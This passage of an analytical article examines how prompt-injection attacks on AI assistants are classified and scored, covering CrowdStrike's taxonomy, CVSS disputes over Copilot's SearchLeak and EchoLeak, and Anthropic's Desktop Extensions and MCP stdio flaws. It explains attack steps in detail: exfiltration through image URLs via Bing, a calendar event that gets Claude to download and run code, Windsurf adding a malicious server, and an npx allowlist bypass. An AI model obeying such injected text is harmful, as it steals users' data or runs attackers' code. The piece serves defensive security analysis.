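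Four of these are prompting techniques, and the one about copied text is an injection method. CrowdStrike gives no rule in the announcement or its longer explanation for when a variation should get its own entry. Judging by the catalogue's structure, an entry seems to count as new if its channel or wording differs enough from existing entries, but someone still has to decide how much difference is enough.

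A technique that is new to a vendor's catalogue may already have been known elsewhere. The announcement is titled "CrowdStrike Uncovers New Prompt Injection Techniques", but its text more modestly calls them "additions" to the taxonomy. Rehberger's 2023 attack on Google's Bard already relied on users to bring a malicious document into a chat, much as in the entry on copied text. Adversa mentions reordering among the older ways of disguising a prompt, and cutting a command into pieces is closely related to that.

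The count is a fair measure of how detailed the catalogue is, and a team that wants varied test cases will get more from 220 entries than from 150. But the total also rises if CrowdStrike splits an entry in two, and it doesn't measure how often attackers use a technique or how often the technique works. It also doesn't measure how many defences a company needs, because if an assistant has no way to send data out, a thief gains little however the attack is worded.

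Other ways of sorting the same attacks give far smaller numbers. CrowdStrike itself groups them into four classes for teams that need something easy to remember. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, also has four categories, based on the attack's effect. In *The Summer of Johann* (August 2025), Willison reviewed a series of Rehberger's findings in many products and traced the data thefts to a handful of patterns, including the image trick and overly broad lists of allowed sites.

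### Public lists to check against

A reader who doubts that an attack is new can look for it in several public classifications, which differ in what they classify.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the CWE, the catalogue of weaknesses used in CVE entries, and released version 5.0 in October 2026 (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines it as building prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing users' input from developers' directions. The CWE Program (2024) added the entry with help from its AI working group. Both outsiders and MITRE's staff can propose entries, and MITRE (2026) lists its own content team as the submitter of an AI-related entry from April.

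CWE-1427 is a "base" entry, which according to MITRE's *CWE-1427* should be mostly independent of any particular technology but detailed enough to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention. Makers do use it; in November 2026, for example, Amazon filed a flaw in its coding service Kiro Web under both CWE-1427 and an older entry for command injection, as CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows. Microsoft could have used CWE-1427 for EchoLeak but chose a broader category.

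MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It accepts realistic demonstrations by red teams as well as real attacks, so a vendor's proof of concept can be enough to get a technique listed. *Prompt Injection*, an online reference page, gives the attack's ATLAS number as AML.T0051 and matches it to six CWE entries, so even an organised public list can have several entries for the same attack.

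OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications puts prompt injection first. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, starts with hijacking an agent's goal, which is largely the same problem in a program that can act. Volunteers propose and discuss the risks. Each list has only ten places, so an attack that is missing from them isn't necessarily new.

The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and gives prompt injection the identifier NISTAML.018. NIST draws on published research and invites comments on drafts, so a recent attack may not appear until the next edition.

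### Three tests for a new class

Attacks in the same class share a root cause, so a new class should have a different root cause from the known ones. This test is not enough on its own, because a vendor can choose to describe a cause as broadly as "The system trusted the wrong thing", which covers all of the summer's attacks, or as narrowly as "Sentry passes strangers' text to agents", which covers a single product. MITRE's standard for a base entry offers a useful level in between, where the cause is general enough to recur in other products but specific enough to suggest a fix.

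It also helps to ask what the attacker must be able to do. A company that has prepared for malicious emails may not have considered an attacker who can alter its model's training. If an attack requires a capability the company hasn't considered, the company has to revise its threat model.

The remaining test is whether the new technique gets past the defences that stop the known class. New wording often gets past a filter, so if that were enough, nearly every entry in CrowdStrike's catalogue could be a class of its own. The test is more informative with defences that work whatever the attacker writes, such as keeping untrusted text away from tools that can send data.

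Indirect prompt injection, named by Greshake and colleagues in 2023, passed the test on capability because the attacker no longer needed access to the chat. It passed the test on defences because banning abusive users no longer helped. It failed the test on root cause, which was the same as for direct prompt injection, so the name, though very useful, describes a branch of a known class. An attack that passed all three tests would be a new class.

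A new attack on AI systems should also be compared with older attacks on ordinary software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the firm Pandex studied 8,565 files that websites publish to guide AI agents. It found 237 outdated or mistaken references, some to software packages that no longer existed. An attacker can register an abandoned name and wait for an agent to install whatever is there. This isn't prompt injection, because the website's owner wrote the instruction in good faith, but criminals were taking over abandoned package names long before agents existed.

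The table compares each of the summer's announcements with the nearest known class.

| Announcement | Nearest known class | Different root cause? | Different capability? | Do known defences fail? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenet Security: agentjacking and ghostjacking | Indirect prompt injection | No | No, the attacker plants text that an agent will read | Filters can; network limits and human approval should work | New targets |
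| CrowdStrike: the five techniques above | Direct and indirect prompt injection | No | No | Filters can; limits on tools should work | New entries for variants |
| Manifold: forged clicks | Confused deputy | No | No, the attacker runs a script on a trusted page | No, a check on the click is enough | A flaw in one product |
| Memory planted by email | Indirect prompt injection | No | No, the attacker sends an email | Partly, since starting a new conversation doesn't help | A variant with lasting effects |
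| Semgrep: poisoned model | Training-data poisoning | No | No, the attacker alters a model and shares it | Prompt filters do, but they were never a defence against poisoning | A cheap example of a known class |
| PromptArmor: changing connectors | None | Not an attack | Not an attack | One-time approval fails | A measurement of risk |
| Adversa AI: encrypted instructions in Grok | Indirect prompt injection | No | No, the attacker publishes a web page | Filters do; tracking where text came from should work | A new technique |

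None of these attacks is a new class. The planted-memory attack comes closest to being a separate branch because its effects outlast the conversation, but Brodt and colleagues already treat persistence in memory as a stage that many attacks go through. Some of the answers about defences are predictions. For instance, nobody has published a test of FIDES on Grok. Adversa's claim would be considerably stronger if a system that tracked the source of text lost track of it during decryption.

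### The case for finer names, and against

Broad categories are of limited use for writing detection rules. HiddenLayer's *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* argues for the vendor's own catalogue on the grounds that the OWASP list and ATLAS are useful at a high level but too coarse to guide defences at the level of individual prompts. The July additions, for example, need different defences. A developer can strip imitation markers from incoming text, but that won't stop a rule that waits for a trigger word, which a team might catch only by testing over several turns of a conversation. CrowdStrike suggests attaching its entry numbers to test results and incident records so that a team can see which techniques it has never tried.

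However, attack names work as a shared vocabulary only if people use the same ones. Saban (2026), in *A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection*, found "surprisingly little consensus" on how to classify prompt injection attacks, and his employer, the vendor Lasso Security, responded by building another taxonomy. HiddenLayer is less likely to create duplicates, because it offers its taxonomy as branches under the prompt injection entries in existing frameworks. Tenet coined two names in two months, agentjacking and ghostjacking, for flaws that it says follow the same pattern. A customer who hears that a product stops agentjacking could easily conclude that they need another product to stop ghostjacking.

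Readers can also mistake a growing catalogue for a growing threat. CrowdStrike's total rose by nearly half between the Pangea poster and November 2026, but only observed attacks, such as prompt injections found on live websites, can show that criminals are doing more. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) avoided giving this impression by presenting Adversa's attack and one on Microsoft 365 Copilot from the same week as further cases of a root cause that language models cannot fix.

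The finer names therefore help most with filters and detection rules, which have to recognise particular wordings. Limiting what the model can reach and do requires far fewer than 220 names. CrowdStrike sells products that detect prompt injection, but it warns in its own guide that you can't "filter your way out" of the problem and recommends such limits.

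## SearchLeak: one flaw with several severity ratings

An attack can do serious harm without being new. In June 2026 the security vendor Varonis announced SearchLeak, a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an employee's mail, calendar and files. Varonis acknowledged that two of the attack's three steps relied on old kinds of web bug. Varonis and Microsoft both called the flaw critical, but Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 out of 10, which is medium. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which is high, and the news site TechRadar reported a score of 10.

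### One click on a Microsoft link

An attacker could send the victim a link to Copilot's own search page. The page's address has a space for search terms, and as Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains, Copilot treated any text there as instructions. The attacker could use that space to tell Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. The victim only had to click the link. Because it led to a genuine Microsoft site, software that blocks suspicious domains would probably have let it through.

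Microsoft tried to block unwanted images by wrapping each finished Copilot answer in a code block, which makes a browser show HTML as plain text instead of acting on it. But Copilot displays an answer while still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the answer was wrapped. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

The content security policy still limited where images could come from. As with EchoLeak, the attack got around this limit by using another Microsoft service. The policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search fetches any image URL it receives. The victim's browser sent Bing a URL on the attacker's server that contained the subject line, and Bing's server then requested that URL.

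Varonis prints the whole prompt and shows the attack in a video, but gives no success rate. The prompt takes the subject line of one email, which can do damage because subject lines often contain login codes. Varonis also says an attacker could steal salary data, earnings reports and acquisition plans. That is plausible because Copilot searches with the user's own permissions, but the printed prompt doesn't take any files.

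Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published its record of it on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis's report. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw as not exploited and requiring no action from customers.

### Where the four ratings came from

"Critical" is the highest of Microsoft's four severity labels, above Important, Moderate and Low. The label and the CVSS score come from separate scales, so Microsoft could call the flaw critical and still score it 6.5.

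The 10 seems to have come from confusing Microsoft's severity label with a numerical score. Varonis wrote that Microsoft had given the flaw "a max severity rating of critical". Toulas's BleepingComputer story, *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool*, also described the rating as maximum severity and critical. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* credited BleepingComputer and reported "10/10 critical". Neither Microsoft nor NVD gave that score. TechRadar's headline also included "patch now", although readers had nothing to patch.

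NVD did rate the flaw 7.5. The Hacker News reported both that CVSS score and Microsoft's 6.5, but The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* said that NVD's entry showed the same 6.5 as Microsoft's. A copy of NVD's change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on a vulnerability tracker, shows that NVD received Microsoft's assessment on 4 June and added its own on 8 June. An NVD entry can show both, which may explain The Next Web's mistake.

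The two assessments differ only on whether the attack requires user interaction. Microsoft answered yes and NVD answered no, as Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) also noted. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, defines an attack as requiring user interaction if someone other than the attacker has to take part. The victim of SearchLeak has to click a link, so Microsoft's answer is correct.

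It isn't clear why NVD decided otherwise. Varonis hadn't yet published its report, and the only reference NVD added was Microsoft's advisory, whose one-sentence description doesn't mention a click. But NVD already had Microsoft's assessment, which counted a click. NVD's score was still 7.5 on 19 June, four days after Varonis published its report, according to vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026).

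The error has also affected other people's descriptions of the attack. The automated analysis on vuln.today relies on NVD's rating of no user interaction and describes an attacker who sends a poisoned email or document, which is much closer to EchoLeak than to SearchLeak. But it also includes a warning that this rating looks unusual and that readers should check it against Microsoft's advisory.

### From eight answers to a score

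Under CVSS version 3.1, which both organisations used, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how easily an attacker can exploit it:

- Attack Vector: can the attacker work over a network, or only from nearby or with physical access?
- Attack Complexity: does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control?
- Privileges Required: what access must the attacker already have?
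- User Interaction: must another person take part?

Three more questions concern harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated None, Low or High. The remaining question, Scope, is whether the harm extends beyond the flawed part of the system to something under a different security authority. FIRST assigns a number to each answer, and NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formula as FIRST for combining them.

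The formula starts with exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Microsoft and NVD gave EchoLeak the same ratings on all four CVSS exploitability metrics. The attack works over a network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77), and needs neither privileges (0.85) nor user interaction (0.85). Multiplying these four values by the formula's constant, 8.22, gives an exploitability score of 3.887.

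Next, the formula combines the three kinds of harm, with High worth 0.56, Low 0.22 and None 0:

Combined harm = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

The conversion to an impact figure depends on Scope:

- Unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × combined harm
- Changed: Impact = 7.52 × (combined harm − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined harm − 0.02)¹⁵

The base score formula adds impact and exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, caps the result at 10, and rounds it up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

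NVD rated EchoLeak's harm to confidentiality as High, its other harms as None, and its Scope as Unchanged. This makes the combined harm 0.56 and the impact 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding the exploitability score of 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft also rated confidentiality High, but it rated integrity Low and set Scope to Changed. Combined harm is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657, and the longer formula gives an impact of 4.717. Adding exploitability gives 8.604, and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.292, which rounds to 9.3.

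The table shows what each choice contributes. All the rows share the same answers on Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required, Confidentiality and Availability.

| Case | User Interaction | Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, as Microsoft scored it | None | Changed | Low | 9.3 (Critical) |
| EchoLeak, with only Microsoft's choice on Scope | None | Changed | None | 8.6 (High) |
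| EchoLeak, with only Microsoft's choice on Integrity | None | Unchanged | Low | 8.2 (High) |
| EchoLeak and SearchLeak, as NVD scored both | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 (High) |
| SearchLeak, as Microsoft scored it | Required | Unchanged | None | 6.5 (Medium) |
| SearchLeak, with Microsoft's EchoLeak choices on Scope and Integrity | Required | Changed | Low | 8.2 (High) |

Under this formula, a flaw that only discloses data can't score above 8.6, no matter how easy the attack is or how valuable the data. TechRadar's 10 was therefore impossible for SearchLeak as Microsoft had described it. EchoLeak's critical CVSS rating also depends on the small integrity component, even though Aim Labs demonstrated only data theft.

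Microsoft's choice is still defensible, because FIRST's definition of integrity includes the trustworthiness of information and the attacker can influence what Copilot writes, for instance by making it omit the malicious email from its sources. But the SearchLeak attacker also puts content into Copilot's answer, and Microsoft recorded no harm to integrity for SearchLeak.

Scope is just as debatable. One analyst could argue that Copilot, the mailbox and the file store are separate systems, so a flaw in Copilot that exposes the other two changes Scope. Another could argue that Scope is unchanged because Copilot uses the employee's existing permissions and everything belongs to one Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft chose Changed for EchoLeak and Unchanged for SearchLeak, although both attacks make Copilot expose an employee's data through an image request to another Microsoft service. Neither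 Microsoft nor NVD gives its reasoning in the EchoLeak record. If Microsoft had rated Scope and Integrity for SearchLeak as it did for EchoLeak, SearchLeak would have scored 8.2 against EchoLeak's 9.3, and the only difference would have been the click that SearchLeak requires.

Even EchoLeak arguably requires user interaction, because the employee has to ask Copilot a question. FIRST asks whether a user "must participate in some manner", and its example is an exploit that works only while an administrator installs an application. That is also an ordinary action that the attacker needn't have prompted. On that reading, Microsoft's score for EchoLeak would fall to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5. "Zero-click" would still be a fair description, because the employee never has to click anything the attacker sent, but it doesn't mean the same thing as "no user interaction" in CVSS.

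The arithmetic is not the main source of these disagreements. FIRST's specialists fitted the formula to their own judgements of how severe various combinations of answers should be. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* found that the formula's scores differed from recorded expert opinion by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, much less than the 1.8-point gap between the two EchoLeak scores.

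It is harder to know how typical such a gap is. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of language models that score bug reports, cites a flaw scored 8.1 on the bug bounty platform Huntr and 3.5 by NVD, but notes that no benchmark records how far independent assessors disagree about the same report. It also warns that a score negotiated between the parties can reflect the reporter's account of the flaw, a risk that applies to security vendors' reports. FIRST says the maker, or someone acting for it, usually produces the base score, but a security vendor can also publish a score that nobody else has agreed to.

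### What the base score leaves out

A base score is meant to stay the same over time and for every customer. FIRST tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case, so the score can't reflect what an assistant can reach at a particular company. The flaw gets the same score whether Copilot finds only canteen menus for an employee or unpublished accounts for a finance director.

CVSS has optional environmental metrics for this, which customers fill in themselves. Before Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, a company whose Copilot could reach little of value could have changed the harm to confidentiality from High to Low, lowering Microsoft's score of 6.5 to 4.3. A law firm could have rated confidentiality as especially important, raising the 6.5 to 8.3. Readers of a threat report rarely see such figures because, according to FIRST, organisations typically publish only the base metrics.

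The base score also leaves out the likelihood of an attack. The optional temporal metrics partly account for it by adjusting the score for the maturity of any exploit code, the availability of a fix and confidence in the report. Microsoft recorded unproven exploit code and an official fix for SearchLeak, which lowers its score from 6.5 to 5.7. These metrics can never raise a score, and together they can lower it by only about a fifth, so a flaw that no criminal has ever used can keep most of its points.

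CVSS also has no direct measure of how reliably an attack works. This matters especially for AI products, because a language model may follow a malicious instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. The nearest metric is Attack Complexity, which has only two values. Low means the attacker can expect repeatable success, and High means success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. Neither fits a model that follows the instruction a third of the time, especially if the attacker can easily send another email.

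Microsoft rated the attack complexity of both EchoLeak and SearchLeak as Low. It chose High for another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24299, which STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists with a base score of 5.3. That flaw's other base metrics match Microsoft's for SearchLeak, so complexity accounts for the whole 1.2-point difference between the two scores. Outsiders can't check whether Low was right for SearchLeak or EchoLeak, because neither Varonis nor Aim Labs published a success rate.

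### Measures of likelihood and urgency

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that somebody will observe exploitation activity against a flaw within the next 30 days. EchoLeak's estimate on 16 November 2026 was about 7 per cent (0.0717), according to GCVE's copy of its record, which put it at the 94th percentile of flaws.

This is a strange result for a flaw that Microsoft had fixed on its own servers 18 months earlier. Attackers might still try the technique, and observers might count the attempts, but customers no longer need to act. SearchLeak's EPSS estimate was much lower in June 2026. One tracker's page, also called *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), put it at 0.5 per cent, while vuln.today gave 0.08 per cent. EPSS estimates change daily, so quoting one without its date isn't very useful.

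Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the single number with a few questions that help an organisation decide how soon to act. CISA publishes its answers to three of them: whether there is exploitation, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether the technical impact is partial or total. In its answers for EchoLeak, dated 14 June 2025, CISA recorded no exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and total impact. For SearchLeak, it also recorded no exploitation, but judged that the attack could not be automated and that the impact was partial.

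The difference on automation makes sense, since the SearchLeak attacker has to get somebody to click. The difference on impact is harder to understand, because Varonis describes an attacker who can direct Copilot to search anything the victim has access to, which is at least as broad as the theft in EchoLeak. People still have to make these judgements, although SSVC makes it easy to see each one separately.

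CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists only flaws that attackers are known to have used. SearchLeak isn't on it, according to vuln.today. For customers deciding what to fix first, a listing there is a much stronger reason to hurry than a high base score.

These systems can rank the same flaws very differently. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, Microsoft's forecast of exploitation. The study sorted the scores into levels and calculated Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.01 for every comparison. Severity and likelihood are different things, so this doesn't prove that any of the systems is wrong. But a vendor that accurately reports only the most alarming score can still give a misleading impression.

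### Scales made for AI

Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI flaws to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework. It covers attacks that manipulate a model's answers, tamper with the model during training, or use the model to infer private information such as its training data. It assigns labels instead of scores. If prompt injection only changes what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately. If prompt injection lets an attacker steal another user's data, Microsoft rates it Critical when the attack requires no user interaction and Important when it requires "one or more clicks".

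SearchLeak should have been rated Important under that rule, but Microsoft labelled it Critical. CVE-2026-24299 also requires user interaction, and Microsoft labelled it Critical too. The rule comes from a November 2024 copy of the classification, so Microsoft may have changed it since. Microsoft also calls the classification a set of guidelines and says that it considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Whatever the reason for these labels, a reader can't infer from "Critical" that an attack is zero-click. The classification is useful for finding out which AI problems Microsoft regards as security flaws, but it includes no figures on how consistently Microsoft's staff apply it.

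OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, is the most ambitious attempt at a numerical scale. The current draft is dated 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). An analyst starts with an ordinary score under CVSS 4.0, the newer version of CVSS, and rates ten factors that could make the flaw more dangerous in an agent. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and a factor for existing defences. The idea is that an agent can amplify an ordinary flaw because it can act through outside tools, keep a memory and pursue a goal over time.

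This could capture some of what a base score omits, but it also gives analysts at least ten more things to disagree about. OWASP attaches a caveat to the method about ordinal and interval scales. Ratings such as low, medium and high rank things without measuring the distance between them, so a formula that does arithmetic on them, as CVSS also does, can produce a number more precise than the judgements behind it.

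Some evidence suggests that people can apply AIVSS consistently. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, used AIVSS to rate the threats it identified. One person assigned the original scores. Eight independent participants from universities and industry then answered the CVSS questions and rated the ten agent factors, after practising on two examples. The researchers calculated a severity band from each set of answers. Pairs of participants had the same band about 92 per cent of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the original band.

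The 92 per cent agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two raters can disagree on several answers and still end up in the same band. The figure also isn't corrected for chance, so it would be easy to reach if most of the threats fell into one band. The test covered only one protocol, and it doesn't show that the bands are right, because raters who follow the same rubric can share its mistakes.

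Other scales have even less support. *SkillVetBench* (2026) uses a language model to rate the risk of skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, and compares its ratings with CVSS. Skills that expose data averaged only 1.84 on CVSS, but the model still rated them suspicious. The paper cites this as an example of the model adding "irreplaceable value". The model could equally be overrating the risk, and the difference between the two scales can't show which is right.

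## Claude Desktop Extensions and MCP: flaws the maker calls intended behaviour

In February and April 2026, two security vendors reported flaws in software built by Anthropic. Unlike Microsoft, which fixed SearchLeak despite disagreeing with NVD about its severity, Anthropic declined to fix them. It largely agreed with the vendors about what its software does, but considered that behaviour intended. Both sides accept that the attacks work, so repeating them can't settle the dispute, which is about who is responsible for keeping strangers' text away from a powerful tool.

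### An event called "Task Management"

Claude Desktop is an app that runs on the user's computer. Users can give Claude new tools by adding Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. One extension, Desktop Commander, lets Claude run commands on the computer.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack through the user's Google Calendar, which Claude can also read. The researchers created an event named "Task Management", with instructions in its description to download code from a public repository and run it. They then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it for me". Claude read the event and ran the code through the extension. An attacker could use this method to read the user's files and steal stored passwords.

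This failure is an indirect prompt injection with Claude as the confused deputy, although LayerX stresses its novelty. Unusually, the calendar event contained no hidden text or disguised commands, so a filter that looks for such tricks would have had little to find.

LayerX also calls the attack "zero-click" and writes that it requires no user interaction. A good deal has to be true before it works, however:

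- The victim uses Claude Desktop and has connected it to a calendar.
- The victim has installed an extension that can run commands.
- The victim has allowed that extension to run without asking each time, according to Anthropic.
- The attacker's event is in the victim's calendar. LayerX doesn't explain how it gets there, but an invitation is the obvious way.
- The victim asks Claude to look at the calendar and act on what it finds.
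- The computer has the programs that the event's steps call for, which in the demonstration were the developer tools git and make.
- Claude takes the event as work to be done and not merely as an appointment.

Anthropic and LayerX describe the permission differently. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, an Anthropic spokesperson says the victim must have installed the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Roy Paz, who led the research at LayerX, says in CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) that Claude doesn't consult the user. Both statements could be true if the computer's owner had earlier told Claude to stop asking. LayerX doesn't describe the permission settings on its test machine. This is a serious omission because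 an attack that works on the default settings would threaten many more people.

LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but doesn't explain how it arrived at either number. It demonstrated the attack with one extension. All extensions run without a sandbox, but Claude can use only the functions an extension offers, so it can't run commands through an extension that only searches notes.

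### A score of 10.0, assigned by the finder

LayerX writes that the flaw "earned a CVSS 10/10", which sounds as if someone outside the company scored it. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the score himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of CVSS. Security vendors may score their own findings, but such a score is not independent evidence of how severe a flaw is.

LayerX's report gives the CVSS score without the metric values behind it, but they are easy to reconstruct. Under version 3.1 (3.0 gives the same result here), a flaw can score 10.0 only if the attack works over a network, has low complexity, needs neither privileges nor user interaction, and causes harm beyond the flawed component (Scope: Changed). The table varies the disputed values and keeps the rest constant, including high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

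| User Interaction | Attack Complexity | Score if Scope is Changed | Score if Scope is Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Required | Low | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| None | High | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Required | High | 8.3 | 7.5 |

User Interaction should be rated Required. The EchoLeak victim only had to ask a question on a related subject, and even there a rating of None was debatable. Here the victim has to ask Claude to read the calendar and act on it. The highest defensible score is therefore 9.6, not 10.0.

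High complexity is harder to justify. Under FIRST's rules for version 3.1, analysts score a flaw as if the software were already in the configuration the attack needs. Most of the preconditions above therefore have no effect on the base score, even though few people will have the right extension and permission. The score suits an administrator whose staff already have that configuration, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a measure of how many people are at risk.

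A better argument for High is that the attacker can't control how Claude interprets a vague request. LayerX says an event like this triggers the attack reliably, but it doesn't report how many times it tried, so either answer could be right.

Analysts could also disagree about Scope. An event in a Google account ends up controlling a separate computer, which supports a rating of Changed. But LayerX's main complaint, that the extensions have no sandbox, supports Unchanged, because it means there is no boundary between the extension and the user's account for the attack to cross.

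Even the lowest score in the table, 7.5, counts as High, so the attack is serious for anyone who meets the preconditions.

### Caution towards the wrong party

Anthropic told Infosecurity Magazine that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It regards the connection between Claude Desktop and local MCP servers as a developer tool whose security boundary depends on which servers users choose to install and what they permit. It advises users to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software.

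That advice protects users from a malicious extension, but the extension in LayerX's demonstration did what its makers promised. The calendar event was written by an attacker whom nobody had decided to trust. A user could check every extension thoroughly and still be vulnerable. Anthropic's point about permission is stronger, because a user who has to approve each command has a chance to notice that a calendar check is about to download code.

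The outside experts CSO Online interviewed disagreed. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said that the purpose of an agent is to chain actions together and that companies should control which extensions their staff install. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, said in effect that Anthropic knew how to do better, since it had already built a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code. Paz said he had tested the AI browsers Comet and Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot, and that they asked permission before going beyond the user's instructions. If he is right, the risk isn't inherent to agents, but he gave no details of the tests.

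### A setting that contains a command

OX Security's report concerns MCP itself. An AI application can connect to an MCP server over a network or start one on the same machine. For a local server, the developer gives Anthropic's software kit a command to run, such as "python", and the name of a file. The kit has the operating system run the command, then exchanges messages with the new program through its standard input and output, a method developers call "stdio".

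OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the kit never checks that the command starts an MCP server. If the command deletes every file on the machine, the kit runs it, receives no proper reply and returns an error only after the files are gone. The kits for other programming languages behave the same way.

This is harmless when developers write the command themselves but dangerous when an application accepts it from someone else. OX Security found several ways this can happen.

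| Way to the setting | Example | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| A settings page open to any visitor | LangFlow | A connection to the server |
| A settings page behind a login | LiteLLM, Bisheng | A valid key for LiteLLM, or a free account on Bisheng |
| An option that the page hides but the server accepts | Letta | An account and an edited request |
| A settings file that an AI assistant can edit | Windsurf | A victim who gives the assistant a prompt from the attacker's website |
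| A public directory of MCP servers | Nine of the 11 directories tested | A victim who installs the listed server |

Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, already allowed only certain commands to prevent this problem. OX Security got past the restriction in one step by using npx, an allowed command that runs JavaScript packages and can also run any other command passed to it as an argument.

The attack on Windsurf, a coding tool, is a prompt injection. The victim copies a harmless-looking prompt from a website. When Windsurf fetches content from that site, it receives different text, which makes it add a new server to its own settings, and the server's command runs at once. OX Security calls this "zero-click", although the victim has visited a site and copied a prompt. The official description in NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* more carefully says that the command runs "without further user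 interaction". OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* rates the flaw Critical, while vuln.today's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) lists it at 8.0, which is High.

The directories are a different problem. OX Security submitted a harmless test entry to 11 of them and nine published it, which is a good reason to distrust the directories. But an attacker who can persuade someone to install a server doesn't need the stdio setting, because they can put malicious code in the server itself.

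### "Expected"

The only word from Anthropic on the record is "expected", according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. OX Security's account of its correspondence with Anthropic gives a fuller position, that stdio is a secure default and developers must check their own inputs. Anthropic didn't answer VentureBeat's questions, but nine days after OX Security first contacted it in January, it changed its security guidance to say that developers should use stdio with caution.

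VentureBeat explains the technical argument for Anthropic's position. Stdio is meant to start programs, and anyone who can edit the setting is supposed to be allowed to run commands on that machine. If the kit restricted the command, it would either break legitimate servers or leave attackers to hide their code inside the program that the command starts. Cantina notes that the MCP project's own security guidance already treats setting up a local server as a risk of running arbitrary code, and calls for explicit consent and a sandbox.

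In *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* (2026), Ben Hirschberg, a co-founder of another security vendor, ARMO, accepts that OX Security's research is sound and that the flaws in downstream products are real. But he points out that developers' tools have run commands from settings files for years. A JavaScript package can run a command when someone installs it, and the data-analysis tool Jupyter starts programs from a file that looks almost the same as an MCP setting. Some of these tools require less consent than MCP does. Claude Desktop and Cursor require approval for each server and a restart, whereas a project opened in the code editor VS Code can, by his account, run a command on the host without any check. He thinks OX Security singled out MCP because Anthropic's name attracts attention.

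His comparison fits a developer who installs a package on their own laptop, but it fits LangFlow badly because there a stranger supplies a command for someone else's server. Hirschberg covers such cases with an example from Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Git runs any script it finds in a folder called "hooks", and nobody regards that as a flaw. But in 2024 researchers found that a malicious repository could write into that folder while a user was downloading the repository, and this flaw received a CVE entry and a score of 9.0. The fault lay in letting outside input reach the folder, and by the same reasoning LangFlow is responsible for fixing its own flaw.

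Developers' tools run commands from these files on the assumption that a person has looked at them first. Hirschberg thinks AI has weakened that assumption, because a coding agent can now edit the files itself after reading a malicious web page, as Windsurf did. He concludes that all such files need better protection, not only MCP's.

### Would one change protect everyone?

OX Security replies that thousands of developers will never all check their inputs correctly, so the check belongs in the kit. Its report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, proposes that the kits run only commands that are declared in advance or on an approved list. It says one such change would "instantly" protect every project downstream.

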